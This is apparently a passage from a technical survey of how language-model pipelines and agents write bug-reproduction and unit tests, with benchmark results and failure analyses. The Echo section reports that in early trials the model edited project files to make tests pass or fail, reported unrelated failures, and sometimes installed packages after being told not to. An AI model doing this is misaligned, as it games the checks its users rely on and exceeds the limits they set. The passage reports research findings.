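The increase from 3.6% to 9.4% came from a change in the patch format, not from better testing skill. The standard format for code changes requires exact line numbers and word-for-word copies of the surrounding lines, and GPT-4 used it to produce a usable patch for only 48.6% of the issues. Mündler and colleagues designed a format in which the model inserts or replaces whole functions and can get their location slightly wrong, which raised the share of usable patches to 89.5%.

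*Large Language Models are Few-shot Testers* (2022) introduced LIBRO, the oldest system in the table, for Java. LIBRO shows the model a few bug reports paired with tests, samples many tests for the new report, runs them and ranks the results. On 750 bugs from Defects4J, a standard collection of Java bugs, it wrote a reproducing test for 251 but ranked one first for only 149 of those. Mündler and colleagues' Python version samples five tests and submits the one whose error most resembles the issue. Resemblance is a weak guide because a test that calls the right function incorrectly can produce an error full of words from the issue.

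SWE-agent, a repair agent given new instructions, wrote failing tests for fewer issues than LIBRO but succeeded on more, so its failing tests more often reproduced the reported bug. When Mündler and colleagues also told it to run the tests before submitting, without explaining how, it succeeded on 51 issues instead of 44. That difference could be due to chance, but later experiments give much stronger evidence that running tests helps.

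Many later papers report 15.2% for LIBRO and 19.2% for the best SWE-agent result. Those figures come from the same runs, but they are the shares of issues with a fail-to-pass test, not success rates.

### Finding the right code and the right test file

In a separate experiment on 172 of the Lite issues, Mündler and colleagues varied the information they gave GPT-4 in a single prompt. With only the files found by a keyword search, it succeeded on 14 issues (8.1%). When they also supplied the test file that needed changing, it succeeded on 26 (15.1%). Showing it the reference fix and the files that the fix changed raised success only to 10.5%, and an incorrect fix produced the same rate.

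An existing test file is more helpful than the bug's fix for writing a test that reproduces the bug. The file contains the imports, set-up code and conventions that the new test has to share, while the fix shows only how the program should behave. In 2024, many of GPT-4's tests evidently failed because the model lacked the kind of information found in a test file.

An agent normally has to find the relevant test file itself. *Otter* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline built at IBM that breaks this search into narrow questions. The program lists every file that contains a test, the model names ten that seem relevant to the issue, and the program discards any that don't exist. The model then picks test functions from the remaining files. It chooses files and then functions in the same way to find the focal functions, which are the functions the test should exercise.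 In an early check with GPT-4o, the model's first choice of test file was right 59.1% of the time, and its ten choices included the right file 83.6% of the time.

The model next writes a plan that lists the functions to read and specifies whether to write a new test or modify an old one. The program checks that everything in the plan exists, and the model revises the plan up to five times, stopping earlier if it accepts the plan. The model then writes a complete test function. If the test uses a name without importing it, the program searches the repository for the right module and adds the import.

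Otter does all this without running the test. With GPT-4o, it reproduced 31.4% of the issues in TDD-Bench Verified. That fell to 24.5% without the planning step and to 28.5% without the import repair, so checks by an ordinary program, which take little compute, contributed a fair amount to the result.

The search results helped Mistral Large more than GPT-4o, a stronger model. Without a planning step, Otter reproduced between 107 and 115 of the 449 issues with GPT-4o, whether or not the prompt included the code and tests that the search had found. With Mistral Large, it reproduced 96 when the prompt included the relevant tests and about 80 when it didn't.

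Knowing exactly which lines are faulty seems to matter less than one would expect. When Khatib and colleagues gave their pipeline the exact lines that the reference fix changes, the number of issues it reproduced stayed at 189 of 433. About two dozen issues switched from failure to success, and about as many switched the other way. Zhang and colleagues' agent located the faulty code correctly for fewer than half of the Lite issues. It reproduced 67.8% of those issues and 50.7% of the ones where it had looked in the wrong place. Some of this gap probably exists because a clear issue makes it easier both to locate the faulty code and to reproduce the bug. A test only has to call a function and check the result, so its author can expose a bug without knowing which line causes it. For example, the passenger's complaint about the bus fare is enough to write `fare(6) == 3`.

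In the Java version of the IBM pipeline, Ahmed, Shinnar and colleagues have the model choose the package, imports and file location from lists. The program builds these lists from the package names and test directories already in the repository and the imports in the 50 most relevant files. The model therefore can't invent a package, but it can still choose the wrong one and correct the choice after a failed build.

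A more elaborate search uses a code graph, a map of the repository that links each file to the code and documentation inside it. *Echo* (Fei, Pan and colleagues, 2026) has a model query such a graph, judge whether the results are sufficient and write a better query if they aren't. The agent collects the focal code and three existing tests to use as examples. Fei and colleagues credit the graph with part of Echo's success, because even a reduced version of Echo scored well above an IBM pipeline with a simpler search. But Echo ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the IBM pipeline on GPT-4o, and Echo's prompt also contained a trial fix. Nobody has published a run of Echo without the graph, so the graph's contribution is unknown.

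### Reading the failure

Once a test runs and fails, something has to decide whether the failure is the right one. The simplest judge is a language model that reads the issue and the error. Nashid, Pradel and colleagues (2025), in *Issue2Test*, built their pipeline around this judgement. It begins by asking the model for several possible causes of the bug and writes a separate test for each. It also asks for guidelines on testing in that particular project, which the model supplies from memory. Each test then goes through a loop of up to 20 rounds, and the next step depends on how the test ended:

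| Result on the old code | Next step |
|---|---|
| The test passes | The model changes it so that the bug makes it fail |
| An assertion fails, as the issue would predict | The pipeline keeps the test |
| An assertion fails for another reason | The model revises the assertion |
| The test crashes in the way the issue describes | The pipeline keeps the test |
| The test crashes or can't load for another reason | The model repairs it, with help from a search for missing imports |

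At the end, the model ranks the tests that survived and the pipeline submits one.

For a Django issue about the display names of a field's choices, the first test crashed because the data class it defined had no label identifying its application. The model added the label, and on the next run an assertion about a display name failed. The model judged that this failure matched the issue, and the test turned out to be correct.

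The same judgement was wrong for an issue in Sphinx, a documentation tool. An assertion failed, the model convincingly attributed the failure to the missing feature described in the issue, and the loop stopped. But the test still failed after the reference fix was applied.

Issue2Test reproduced 30.4% of the Lite issues with GPT-4o mini, at a median cost of about 5 cents. In Mündler and colleagues' experiments, SWE-agent succeeded on 9.8% of the same issues with the same model. The two studies define success slightly differently, but that can't explain such a large gap, so most of it must come from the method.

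In *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025), Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues measured how reliably a model can judge whether a test failed for the right reason. Their system, e-Otter, adds a repair loop to Otter. After each run, a model acting as critic reads the issue and the test's output and makes this judgment. If the test did not fail for the right reason, the critic points to the suspicious line in the test, the most relevant passage in the issue and any functions worth reading, and a second call to the model rewrites the test. In one case, GPT-4o had written `ascii.write()`, a common call in the astropy library, although the issue showed the correct call, `tbl.write()`.

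GPT-4o, used as the critic, accepted 176 of Otter's tests, but 49 of those were not fail-to-pass tests. It also rejected 128 of the 449 tests written by the projects' developers, even though all 449 were correct.

Using a critic is still much better than having none. The repair loop raised GPT-4o's score on TDD-Bench Verified from 31.4% to 37.2%. When Ahmed and colleagues removed the critic and had the model repair each test just once, the score was 29.4%, lower than with no repair at all, presumably because the model changed tests that were already correct. More rounds also have limits, as fewer than 2% of the tests that used all ten were fail-to-pass.

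### Writing a passing test and inverting it

AssertFlip, a pipeline by Khatib and colleagues, avoids part of the problem by first having the model write a test that passes on the faulty code and shows the bug. For the ticket machine, that would be `assert fare(6) == 0`. If the test crashes, the model repairs it until it passes. The model then changes the test as little as possible so that it checks for the correct behaviour, which gives `assert fare(6) == 3`.

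The test passed with its original assertion, so the inverted assertion is probably what makes it fail now, rather than a missing import or broken set-up. In one astropy issue, the library wrongly converted a certain kind of array when someone added it to a table. The model first wrote a test asserting that the conversion happens, and the inverted test asserts that it doesn't.

Writing a test that treats the buggy behavior as correct is a useful intermediate step in reproducing a reported bug, though it would be a serious fault in a regression test.

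Inverting an assertion doesn't help if the model has misunderstood the issue. `fare(5) == 0` also passes on the faulty code, and inverting it would produce a test that requires five-year-olds to pay. The model also has to learn the correct fare from the issue. AssertFlip therefore asks a model whether the final failure matches the issue. If it doesn't, the pipeline discards the whole plan and asks for a different one, up to ten times.

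Khatib and colleagues tested their central idea with an unusually clean comparison. They kept GPT-4o, the 433 issues of SWT-Bench Verified and the rest of the pipeline, but asked for a failing test directly:

| Version of AssertFlip | Tests submitted | Issues reproduced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 326 | 189 | 43.6% |
| Failing test requested directly | 330 | 105 | 24.2% |
| No comparison of failure and issue | 352 | 167 | 38.5% |
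| No planning | 351 | 181 | 41.8% |
| No fresh starts | 219 | 141 | 32.5% |

The first two versions each submitted a test for about three quarters of the issues. With inversion, 58% of the submitted tests were correct, compared with 32% without it. The fresh starts also made a large difference, but they raised the average cost per issue from 18 cents to about a dollar.

AssertFlip submits no test when it runs out of attempts. The benchmark counts this as a failure in the success rate, although a developer might well prefer no test to a wrong one.

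### Checking tests against a trial fix

The other way to deal with the missing fix is to have a model write a trial fix. The trial fix may be wrong, but running a test against it gives evidence about whether the test can pass.

IBM's e-Otter++ generates ten tests and uses trial fixes to choose among them. Each test comes from a different prompt so that they don't all contain the same mistake, because sampling the same prompt at a higher randomness setting gave too little variety. Five of the prompts include different amounts of the planning and search results. The other five rewrite the issue by putting it in a standard template, simplifying its language, removing its code, adding a draft test or adding a draft fix. In one issue from SymPy, a mathematics library, the example code used the NumPy package, which the test environment didn't have, and the model copied the example until the code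 was removed. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (2026), a study of why such tests fail, also reports a significant improvement from simple additions to the issue text.

After the repair loop has worked on all ten tests, the selection proceeds by fixed rules:

1. Agentless, an existing repair pipeline, supplies 40 trial fixes, and e-Otter++ keeps the five most frequent.
2. The program runs every test on the old code and on each of the five fixed versions.
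3. It keeps the tests that fail on the old code and pass on at least one fixed version. If there are none, it keeps all ten.
4. Among tests that meet this condition, it prefers those that failed on an assertion to those that crashed.
5. It breaks ties by choosing the test that covers most of the changed lines.

Ahmed and colleagues compared this procedure with simpler choices from the same ten tests on TDD-Bench Verified:

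| How the program chooses | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 36.0% | 44.7% |
| By coverage alone | 40.5% | 47.4% |
| By trial fixes, then coverage | 51.4% | 63.0% |
| Perfect choice | 57.9% | 71.7% |

For both models, the trial fixes closed nearly two thirds of the gap between choosing by coverage and choosing perfectly. They don't have to be correct to do this, because a fix that breaks something elsewhere may still produce the right fare for six-year-olds, which is all `fare(6) == 3` checks.

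Echo, a system by Fei and colleagues, uses a trial fix to improve a single test. It gets one fix from the repair agent Prometheus and shows it to the model along with the retrieved code. The model writes a test, then uses separate calls to work out the command for running it and to compare the failure with the issue. Echo then runs the test on the old code and on the code with the trial fix. If the test doesn't go from failing to passing, the model sees the output and tries again, at most twice.

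Working out the test command is a problem outside benchmarks because projects run their tests in different ways. In early trials, Fei and colleagues saw the model edit project files to make a test pass or fail, or run the entire test suite and report an unrelated failure. They then told it not to edit or install anything or run other tests. It mostly complied, but still sometimes installed packages.

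Echo reproduced 66.28% of the issues in SWT-Bench Verified with Gemini 2.5 Pro, at an average cost of $1.54. Without the check against the trial fix and the retries that follow it, Echo reproduced 59.12%. Adding these steps let it reproduce 44 more issues, but it no longer reproduced 13 others.

On the first attempt, 278 tests passed the check, but only 205 of them were correct by the reference fix. A wrong test can pass because the model can easily make the same mistake in both the fix and the test. For example, it may write a fix that wrongly charges a six-year-old 2 and the test `fare(6) == 2`, which passes on that fix. Echo is especially prone to this because the model is given the trial fix before it writes the test.

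The check can also reject a correct test. On one Django issue, the command stopped working on the trial version because it couldn't find the file that launches the tests. The model made only small changes to the test, apparently treating it as correct.

### ReProAgent's four stages

Zhang and colleagues give the model more freedom within each step. ReProAgent divides the work into four stages, with up to 50 model calls in each:

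1. The model finds suspicious code, using keyword searches and a code graph.
2. It traces how the program gets from the user's call to the failure, and reports the likely cause and the conditions that trigger it.
3. It plans the set-up, the input and the assertion, after looking at how the project's existing tests work.
4. It writes the test, runs it, and revises it for up to 20 rounds.

During these stages the model can also run short pieces of Python to see how the code behaves. ReProAgent doesn't use a trial fix. Its final review covers whether the test matches the issue, whether the failure follows from what the test checks, and whether the failure matches the issue. The second criterion is meant to catch crashes before the test reaches its assertion.

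With GPT-5-mini, ReProAgent reproduced 58.43% of the issues on Lite and 70.30% on Verified, at an average cost of $0.14. These percentages leave out nine Lite issues and two Verified ones. Counting the missing issues as failures would give 56.5% and 70.0%. (LogicStar's combination of agents had already reached 84% on Verified, at an unknown cost.)

The most informative comparison is with OpenHands, a general coding agent, running on the same model. It scored 62.4% on Verified, 7.9 points below ReProAgent, and 38.0% on Lite, more than 20 points below. Zhang and colleagues took the Verified score from the public leaderboard but ran OpenHands themselves on Lite, and their set-up may have lowered its score. OpenHands scored 24 points lower on Lite than on Verified, while AssertFlip, e-Otter++ and ReProAgent all score about 8 to 12 points lower on Lite than on Verified or its IBM counterpart.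 The 7.9-point lead is therefore probably the better estimate of what ReProAgent's four stages add.

Zhang and colleagues also removed one part of ReProAgent at a time, using the cheaper model Qwen3-Coder:

| Version | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Full ReProAgent | 56.88% | 60.05% |
| Without finding suspicious code | 47.83% | 55.89% |
| Without analysing the cause | 53.26% | 56.58% |
| Without planning the test | 52.17% | 57.74% |
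| Without feedback and review | 18.84% | 22.86% |

Feedback and review account for far more of the score than the three stages of preparation. The experiment removed feedback and review together, so it can't separate the effect of running the test from the effect of judging the result. The e-Otter experiment suggests that both are necessary, since repair without a judge made the results worse. ReProAgent's successful tests needed only 1.29 rounds of feedback on average.

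### How much is the method and how much is the model

Several groups tested GPT-4o on the Verified issues, which makes it possible to compare methods while holding the model steady:

| Method, with GPT-4o | Issues reproduced |
|---|---|
| One prompt, tolerant edit format | 14.3% |
| LIBRO | 17.8% |
| Otter | 31.4% |
| Otter++ | 37.0% |
| AssertFlip | 43.6% |
| e-Otter++ | 51.4% |

Changing only the method more than tripled GPT-4o's score. Otter++ is an intermediate version that chooses among five tests by how they fail on the old code, without trial fixes. The e-Otter++ figure is from TDD-Bench Verified and the others are from SWT-Bench Verified, but the two benchmarks share most of their issues, and Otter++ scores 37.0% on both.

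A better model can raise scores just as much. OpenHands scored 27.7% on SWT-Bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 62.4% with GPT-5-mini, although the two entries may not use the same version of OpenHands. The gain from a new model depends on the method. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on TDD-Bench Verified added 1.8 points to Otter++ and 11.6 points to e-Otter++. Claude wrote more varied correct tests, but only e-Otter++ had a good way to select them.

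The newest systems can't be ranked by their headline scores because each uses a different model. On SWT-Bench Verified, e-Otter++ scores 62.1% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Echo scores 66.3% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ReProAgent scores 70.3% with GPT-5-mini. Any of these differences could disappear if the systems all used the same model. ReProAgent's score alone ranges from 52.66% with GLM-4.6 to 70.30% with GPT-5-mini on the same benchmark.

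A score can also mislead because of the issues it was measured on. Zhang and colleagues' table for Verified lists Issue2Test at 33.33%, but Nashid and colleagues measured that rate on only the 90 Lite issues that are also in SWE-bench Verified. Those issues tend to be clearer than the rest of Lite. AssertFlip reproduced 45.5% of the Lite issues that are also in SWT-Bench Verified and 31.4% of the others.

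Differences in how papers count issues can make nearly equal results look further apart. On Lite, Zhang and colleagues report 58.43% for ReProAgent with GPT-5-mini and 56.88% with Qwen3-Coder. The first figure is 156 of 267 issues. The second matches 157 of the full 276, so ReProAgent seems to have reproduced one more issue with Qwen3-Coder, despite the lower percentage.

OpenHands with GPT-5-mini beats every GPT-4o pipeline in the table, although it wasn't designed for writing tests. It costs about 11 cents per issue. A general agent with a capable model runs its tests, reads the errors and tries again, which are the steps that mattered most in ReProAgent. Specialised methods can still improve on this, but the gain was about eight points in the one comparison on Verified that used the same recent model.

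## Why generated reproduction tests fail

OpenHands with GPT-5-mini fails to reproduce more than a third of the issues in SWT-Bench Verified, and the reasons are not clear from its success rate. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) examines 435 failed tests one by one and sorts them by cause. The tests came from OpenHands and from AssertFlip, the pipeline that writes a passing test and then inverts it. Each tool ran with GPT-4o-mini and, separately, with GPT-5-mini.

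### Sorting 435 failures

Two of the researchers began with six labels. They drew on a list of seven ways generated tests can be invalid, from *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026), a paper on generating tests without a correct program to check them against. Working independently, they labelled each failed test, using its error trace and the issue text, and skipped any that fitted none of the six labels. They then agreed on new labels for the skipped tests and labelled those. A third researcher settled disagreements. Only after that did the team group the labels into three classes:

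| Class | Label | What goes wrong | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical failure (258) | Environment error | Something breaks before the test runs | 120 |
| | Wrong API call | The test uses a library incorrectly | 101 |
| | Output format inconsistency | The test expects the right result in the wrong format | 26 |
| | Not implemented | The tool submits no actual test | 7 |
| | Incorrect file reference | The test refers to a wrong file path | 4 |
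| Misimplementation (158) | Logical failure | The test runs valid steps that don't trigger the bug | 65 |
| | Incorrect assertion | The oracle checks the wrong variable or state | 58 |
| | Incorrect input or mock | The input, or an object standing in for a real one, is wrong | 35 |
| Misunderstood requirement (19) | Edge case | The test overlooks a special case | 13 |
| | Function logic | The model misreads the description of what the code should do | 6 |

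The labellers agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.953. Kappa adjusts for chance agreement and equals (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of cases on which two people agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. A high kappa means that they applied the labels in the same way, but the labels could still be incomplete. For example, a test that stops at a missing module never reaches its assertion, which may also be wrong.

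Filippelli and colleagues conclude that mechanical failures are the most common class, but that ranking depends on how they grouped the labels. In one "output format" failure, from the xarray library, the test compared `('axis', 'azimuth_time')` with the same two names in the opposite order. In a "wrong API call" from SymPy, the test didn't allow for a method that can return `None`. Both could equally count as mistakes about the expected result. If all failures with these two labels were counted as misimplementations, there would be 131 mechanical failures and 285 misimplementations.

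### Three failed tests

In astropy-14309, an issue in an astronomy library, code that identifies file formats crashed with an `IndexError`, which Python raises when a program tries to read a list item that doesn't exist. AssertFlip with GPT-5-mini wrote a test that was correct except for its last line, which asserted that the result was an empty list. The correct result can also be a list of valid formats, so the test failed on the fixed code. As with `fare(6) == 2`, the test triggers the bug but checks for the wrong answer, and the failure is labeled "incorrect assertion".

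In django-13807, Django's `loaddata` command, which loads saved data into a database, crashed if a table's name was also an SQL keyword. The same tool and model wrote a test whose set-up never created the table it needed, so the test crashed because the table didn't exist. The labellers called this a wrong API call.

AssertFlip is supposed to catch broken set-ups by requiring a test to pass before inverting it. However, it allows that first test to pass by expecting an error, and a missing table also causes an error. That may be how this test passed the check.

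In the third case, django-15629, the user typonaut reported in *Errors with db_collation* that Django did not pass a text-comparison setting from a table's primary key to the columns in other tables that refer to it, which caused errors in MySQL. The project filed the bug under migrations, Django's system for changing database tables. OpenHands with GPT-5-mini wrote a well-formed test but ignored the requirement to use the migrations library, so the test's environment was invalid. The label for this failure is "misunderstood function logic".

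OpenHands with GPT-4o-mini failed on the same issue because a module was missing. The labels therefore reflect how far a test ran as well as what the agent that wrote it misunderstood.

### What changes with the tool and the model

The percentages below are shares of the tests that each combination generated.

| Tool and model | Generated | Failed | Mechanical | Misimplementation | Misunderstood requirement |
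|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssertFlip, GPT-4o-mini | 71 | 28 (39.4%) | 10 (14.1%) | 18 (25.4%) | 0 |
| AssertFlip, GPT-5-mini | 263 | 45 (17.1%) | 20 (7.6%) | 21 (8.0%) | 4 (1.5%) |
| OpenHands, GPT-4o-mini | 196 | 180 (91.8%) | 127 (64.8%) | 49 (25.0%) | 4 (2.0%) |
| OpenHands, GPT-5-mini | 464 | 182 (39.2%) | 101 (21.8%) | 70 (15.1%) | 11 (2.4%) |

OpenHands accounts for 362 of the 435 failures, so the overall distribution mostly reflects OpenHands. It also accounts for 115 of the 120 environment errors. Of AssertFlip's 73 failures, 39 are misimplementations and 30 are mechanical failures.

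AssertFlip has few environment errors because its tests must first pass on the old code, which rules out tests that can't start. Its tests can still be wrong. For pytest-5262, OpenHands hit an environment error, while AssertFlip's test failed because its mock did not behave like a real Python file object.

Some environment errors may not come from the test itself. In the example Filippelli and colleagues give for this label, the testing tool pytest rejected a command-line option, which could mean that someone launched the test incorrectly.

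AssertFlip's failure rate is lower partly because it submits nothing when it runs out of attempts. With GPT-4o-mini, it produced only 71 tests for a benchmark of 433 issues. The issues without a submitted test are failures too, but there was no test to label. AssertFlip produced 43 successful tests with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 16 for OpenHands. With GPT-5-mini, AssertFlip produced 218 and OpenHands produced 282. AssertFlip's fixed procedure seems to have helped the weaker model more, while the stronger model did better with the freedom of a general agent like OpenHands.

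These counts only roughly indicate how many issues were solved. OpenHands with GPT-5-mini has 464 tests, more than the number of issues in the benchmark, so some issues must be counted more than once. The paper is also inconsistent about the two largest classes, which make up 30.0% of all generated tests according to its text but 42% according to the counts in its table.

Changing the model from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini more than halved the failure rate with both tools. One example is django-15499, an issue with how Django merges a series of database changes into fewer steps. GPT-4o-mini's test called a method that merges one pair of changes but checked for the result of two merges. GPT-5-mini's test was correct because it passed the whole list to Django's `MigrationOptimizer`, which repeats the merging until no more changes can be merged.

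Filippelli and colleagues also suggest that misunderstood requirements become more common with the better model because tests that used to crash now run far enough to reveal a deeper mistake. Django-15629 fits that explanation, but the increase from 4 of 196 tests to 11 of 464 barely supports it and could easily be chance. The comparison of models within OpenHands is also weak because the researchers reused an existing run for GPT-5-mini but made the GPT-4o-mini run themselves, so the set-up may have differed as well as the model.

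Both models are small and inexpensive, and ReProAgent, by Zhang and colleagues, now outscores both tools on the same benchmark. Nobody has published a similar breakdown for a frontier model. Environment errors would probably make up a smaller share of such a model's failures, judging by their drop in OpenHands from 41.3% of generated tests with GPT-4o-mini to 7.3% with GPT-5-mini.

### A small trial of added guidance

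Warning the model about a known cause of test failure might prevent that failure. Filippelli and colleagues tried this on 11 of the 45 failures from AssertFlip with GPT-5-mini. They wrote a template sentence for each of three failure labels, filled in the relevant library, object or result, and added the sentence to the issue text. For pytest-5262, for example, they told the model to understand and emulate the behaviour of two named Python file interfaces.

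Seven of the 11 new tests were correct. The guidance worked for both issues with incorrect mocks and all three with incorrect assertions, but for only two of the six with wrong API calls, including Django-13807. Another issue, about deleting a web cookie, still failed because the model did not know the library well enough to work out the necessary configuration, so being told to use it properly was little help.

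The trial had no control group, which matters more than its size. It used issues on which AssertFlip had failed, and a language model can fail once and succeed on the next attempt without any new guidance. Running the same 11 issues again with the original text would have shown how many succeeded on a second attempt alone. The success rate is also uncertain, because 7 successes in 11 runs give a 95% interval of about 31% to 89%.

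The guidance also contained information that a user wouldn't normally have. For astropy-14309, it included an instruction to make the assertions reflect "all possible file formats that .ecsv should return", which comes close to stating what was wrong with the first test. Whoever wrote that had to know why the test failed, and a developer without a reference fix may not even know that the test is wrong. The trial does make it plausible that many of these mistakes come from missing information that a model could use if given it, but it doesn't show whether a tool could find that information by itself.

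### Other evidence on the causes

An older paper, *Large Language Models are Few-shot Testers*, also found that missing knowledge of the project was a major problem, based on a manual analysis of 40 of LIBRO's failures on Java bugs. In 13 cases, the project developers' own tests relied on helper functions, some hundreds of lines long, that LIBRO had no information about. In 8, the model misidentified the expected behaviour. In another 11, the bug report was so poor that a person would have struggled with it too.

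The 2026 taxonomy has no label for poor bug reports, probably because annotators had already removed vague issues from the Verified set. Misunderstood requirements account for 19 of the 435 failures, and their share is therefore likely to be higher among ordinary bug reports.

Differences between projects also point to set-up problems. Khatib and colleagues found that AssertFlip with GPT-4o made more project-specific mistakes on Django and Sphinx, which have unusual testing requirements. The extra attempts raised the average cost to $1.43 per Django issue and $1.84 per Sphinx issue, compared with $0.13 for scikit-learn. Zhang and colleagues found that ReProAgent reproduced 74.1% of the Django issues but only 6 of the 28 from Sphinx. A good agent can evidently now handle Django's set-up with little trouble, but something about Sphinx still causes failures.

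Filippelli and colleagues argue that most failures come from superficial assumptions, and fewer from complex logic. Results by issue difficulty give mixed evidence on this. AssertFlip with GPT-4o reproduced 52% of the issues that annotators expected to take under 15 minutes to fix, but only 7 of the 36 expected to take one to four hours. OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no such decline, and a bug that is hard to fix can be easy to reproduce. Still, a test for a complex issue can fail because of a simple mistake, and the error trace will show only that mistake.

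*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-5 on a related task. The models received buggy Java code and existing tests, but no bug report, and had to write a fix and an additional test that exposed the bug. Of 185 faulty tests, 64 (34.6%) did not compile, and another 46 (24.9%) left out a condition needed to trigger the bug.

One of those tests was for Mockito, a Java library for making mock objects. The developers' fix made a comparison method return true immediately when both arguments are the same object. Claude's test called the right method but only tried comparisons involving `null`, which already worked. It passed on both the buggy and the fixed code, as did 55 other tests in the sample. Filippelli and colleagues have no separate label for such tests, and their closest one is "logical failure". A developer could easily mistake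 a test like this for evidence that the bug doesn't exist.

### How developers' reproduction tests differ from their other tests

Developers' reproduction tests look much like the rest of their tests. Hora and Fraser (2026), in *Understanding Bug-Reproducing Tests*, searched 15 popular Python projects for tests whose name or comments contain the word "bug" or "regression" and an issue number. They found 642 in ten of the projects and compared them with all 121,447 tests in the 15 projects:

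| Measure | All tests | Bug-reproducing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Median lines of code | 10 | 11 |
| Median number of assertions | 2 | 2 |
| Mean number of control structures, such as `if` and `for` | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Tests with a `try`/`except` block | 2% | 6% |
| Weak assertions among the 25 most common kinds | 8 | 11 |

About 95% of the bug-reproducing tests cover a single bug. The clearest differences are in how they check results. Hora and Fraser recommend asserting that an error occurs instead of catching it with a `try`/`except` block, which lets the program continue. A weak assertion can let wrong results pass. On the ticket machine, `assertNotEqual(fare(6), 0)` would catch the reported bug but also accept a fix that charges six-year-olds 2. Some developers had copied the user's example from the bug report without adding an assertion, so the test could fail only if the code crashed.

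These differences may partly reflect which projects the tests came from. CPython, the main implementation of Python, supplied 264 of the 642 reproduction tests and Django another 149, while the comparison group mixes tests from all 15 projects, so a habit common in CPython could look like a feature of reproduction tests. The search also missed every reproduction test that its author hadn't labelled as one, and those tests remain in the comparison group.

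Most known failures of generated tests come from models' trouble with environments, libraries and inputs, which matter in any test, or from assertions that check for the wrong result. In the sample by Cai and colleagues, only 3 of the 185 faulty tests had an assertion too weak to distinguish the buggy behaviour from the correct one.

But SWT-Bench would count many tests with weak assertions as successes. A generated test that only checks that the fare isn't 0 fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code, so it never enters a collection of failures. Neither does a test that has no assertion but crashes until someone fixes the bug. To find out whether models share the developers' habit, researchers would have to examine the generated tests that succeed.

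## Writing tests for code that already exists

In the older and more common testing task, an agent receives existing code, sometimes with a few tests, and has to write more tests without a bug report. There is no fix to run the new tests against, so researchers mostly evaluate them by coverage and mutation score. Most tools produce regression tests, so they usually repair or discard a test that fails on the current code, even when a real bug causes the failure.

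### A loop guided by coverage

A coverage report lists the lines that no test runs, and a program can pass that list to a model. Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger (2024), in *CoverUp*, built a Python tool around this idea. Suppose the ticket machine has correct code and a single test, `fare(5) == 0`, which never reaches `return 3`. CoverUp would proceed like this:

1. It runs the existing tests and records the lines and branches they miss.
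2. It cuts the source code into short excerpts, usually one function each, that contain missed lines.
3. It sends the model an excerpt, names the lines that don't execute and asks for tests that reach them. The model can look up other definitions in the project.
4. It runs the new tests and measures coverage again.
5. It keeps a test such as `fare(40) == 3`, which passes and reaches a new line. If a test fails or adds no coverage, CoverUp tells the model what went wrong and asks for a better one. Simpler tools just discard the test.
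6. It runs the enlarged suite as a whole, because one test can change a setting that makes another fail. It can then start again with whatever lines are still missing.

Small details of the prompt affect the tests the model writes. CoverUp prints a number beside each missed line in the code excerpt because the model tended to write tests that didn't improve coverage when the excerpt gave only the number of its first line.

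With GPT-4o, CoverUp reached 60% combined line and branch coverage on difficult open-source Python code. CodaMosa, an earlier tool that queries a language model only when its automatic search stops making progress, reached 45%. Nearly 40% of CoverUp's successes came from the follow-up messages in step 5.

The weakness of this loop is that step 5 rejects useful tests if they add no coverage. For example, it would reject `fare(6) == 3` if the suite already had tests at ages 5 and 40.

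### A loop guided by mutants

A mutation-guided loop would keep that test, because it kills a mutant that the others miss. Meta already uses mutants to guide test generation on its own code. *Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes AdverTest, a system in which one agent writes tests and another writes mutants designed to survive them.

Both agents start from the same code. The test writer produces a first suite, say with tests for ages 5 and 40, while the mutant writer produces dozens of mutants, each with one line changed. AdverTest discards mutants that don't compile, runs the suite on the rest and lists the survivors, which here would include `age <= 6`. It then shows the test writer the original and changed lines and prompts it for a test that passes on the original code and fails on the mutant. The natural test here is `fare(6) == 3`.

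The mutant writer then adds mutants on lines that no test runs and tries new changes on lines where earlier mutants survived. The agents alternate for a fixed number of turns, and the test writer always goes last so that it can respond to every batch of mutants. To save money, AdverTest doesn't immediately check whether a new test kills its intended mutant. Any mutant still alive comes up again in the next round.

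Chang and colleagues tried this on 200 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs. A suite detects a bug if at least one of its tests fails on the buggy version but not on the fixed one.

| Tool | Bugs detected | Line coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Randoop | 30.2% | 38.4% |
| EvoSuite | 44.4% | 69.5% |
| HITS, with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| AdverTest, with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66.6% | 62.3% |

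EvoSuite ran the most code but detected far fewer bugs than either model-based tool. AdverTest's closest competitor is HITS, which splits complicated methods into pieces and tests each piece. AdverTest's lead over HITS is statistically significant only when the results from two models are pooled, and most of that lead came from the weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B (57.1% against 33.9%). The five-point lead with DeepSeek could be mostly due to chance.

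"Detected" also has a narrow meaning here. Every tool wrote its tests from the fixed code, and the researchers used the buggy version only for scoring. The figures therefore measure regression testing, meaning how often a suite would catch the bug if someone reintroduced it, rather than how often it would find a bug already in the code.

Working from the fixed code may also help AdverTest more than the other tools, because a mutant can undo the fix. In one bug from JFreeChart, a charting library, the fix used `Math.max` to stop a width from going negative. Two mutants removed that call or replaced it with `Math.min`, which led the test writer to try a block wider than its container. No other tool found that case. Chang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that, for most bugs, the mutants don't change newly added code.

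Their experiment on a sample of 50 bugs, with GPT-OSS-120B, is better evidence that mutants are useful feedback:

| Version of AdverTest | Bugs detected | Line coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 27 | 88.2% |
| Rule-based mutants instead of a model's | 23 | 85.7% |
| Told that mutants survived, but not which | 20 | 77.5% |
| Told only which lines the tests missed | 17 | 80.3% |
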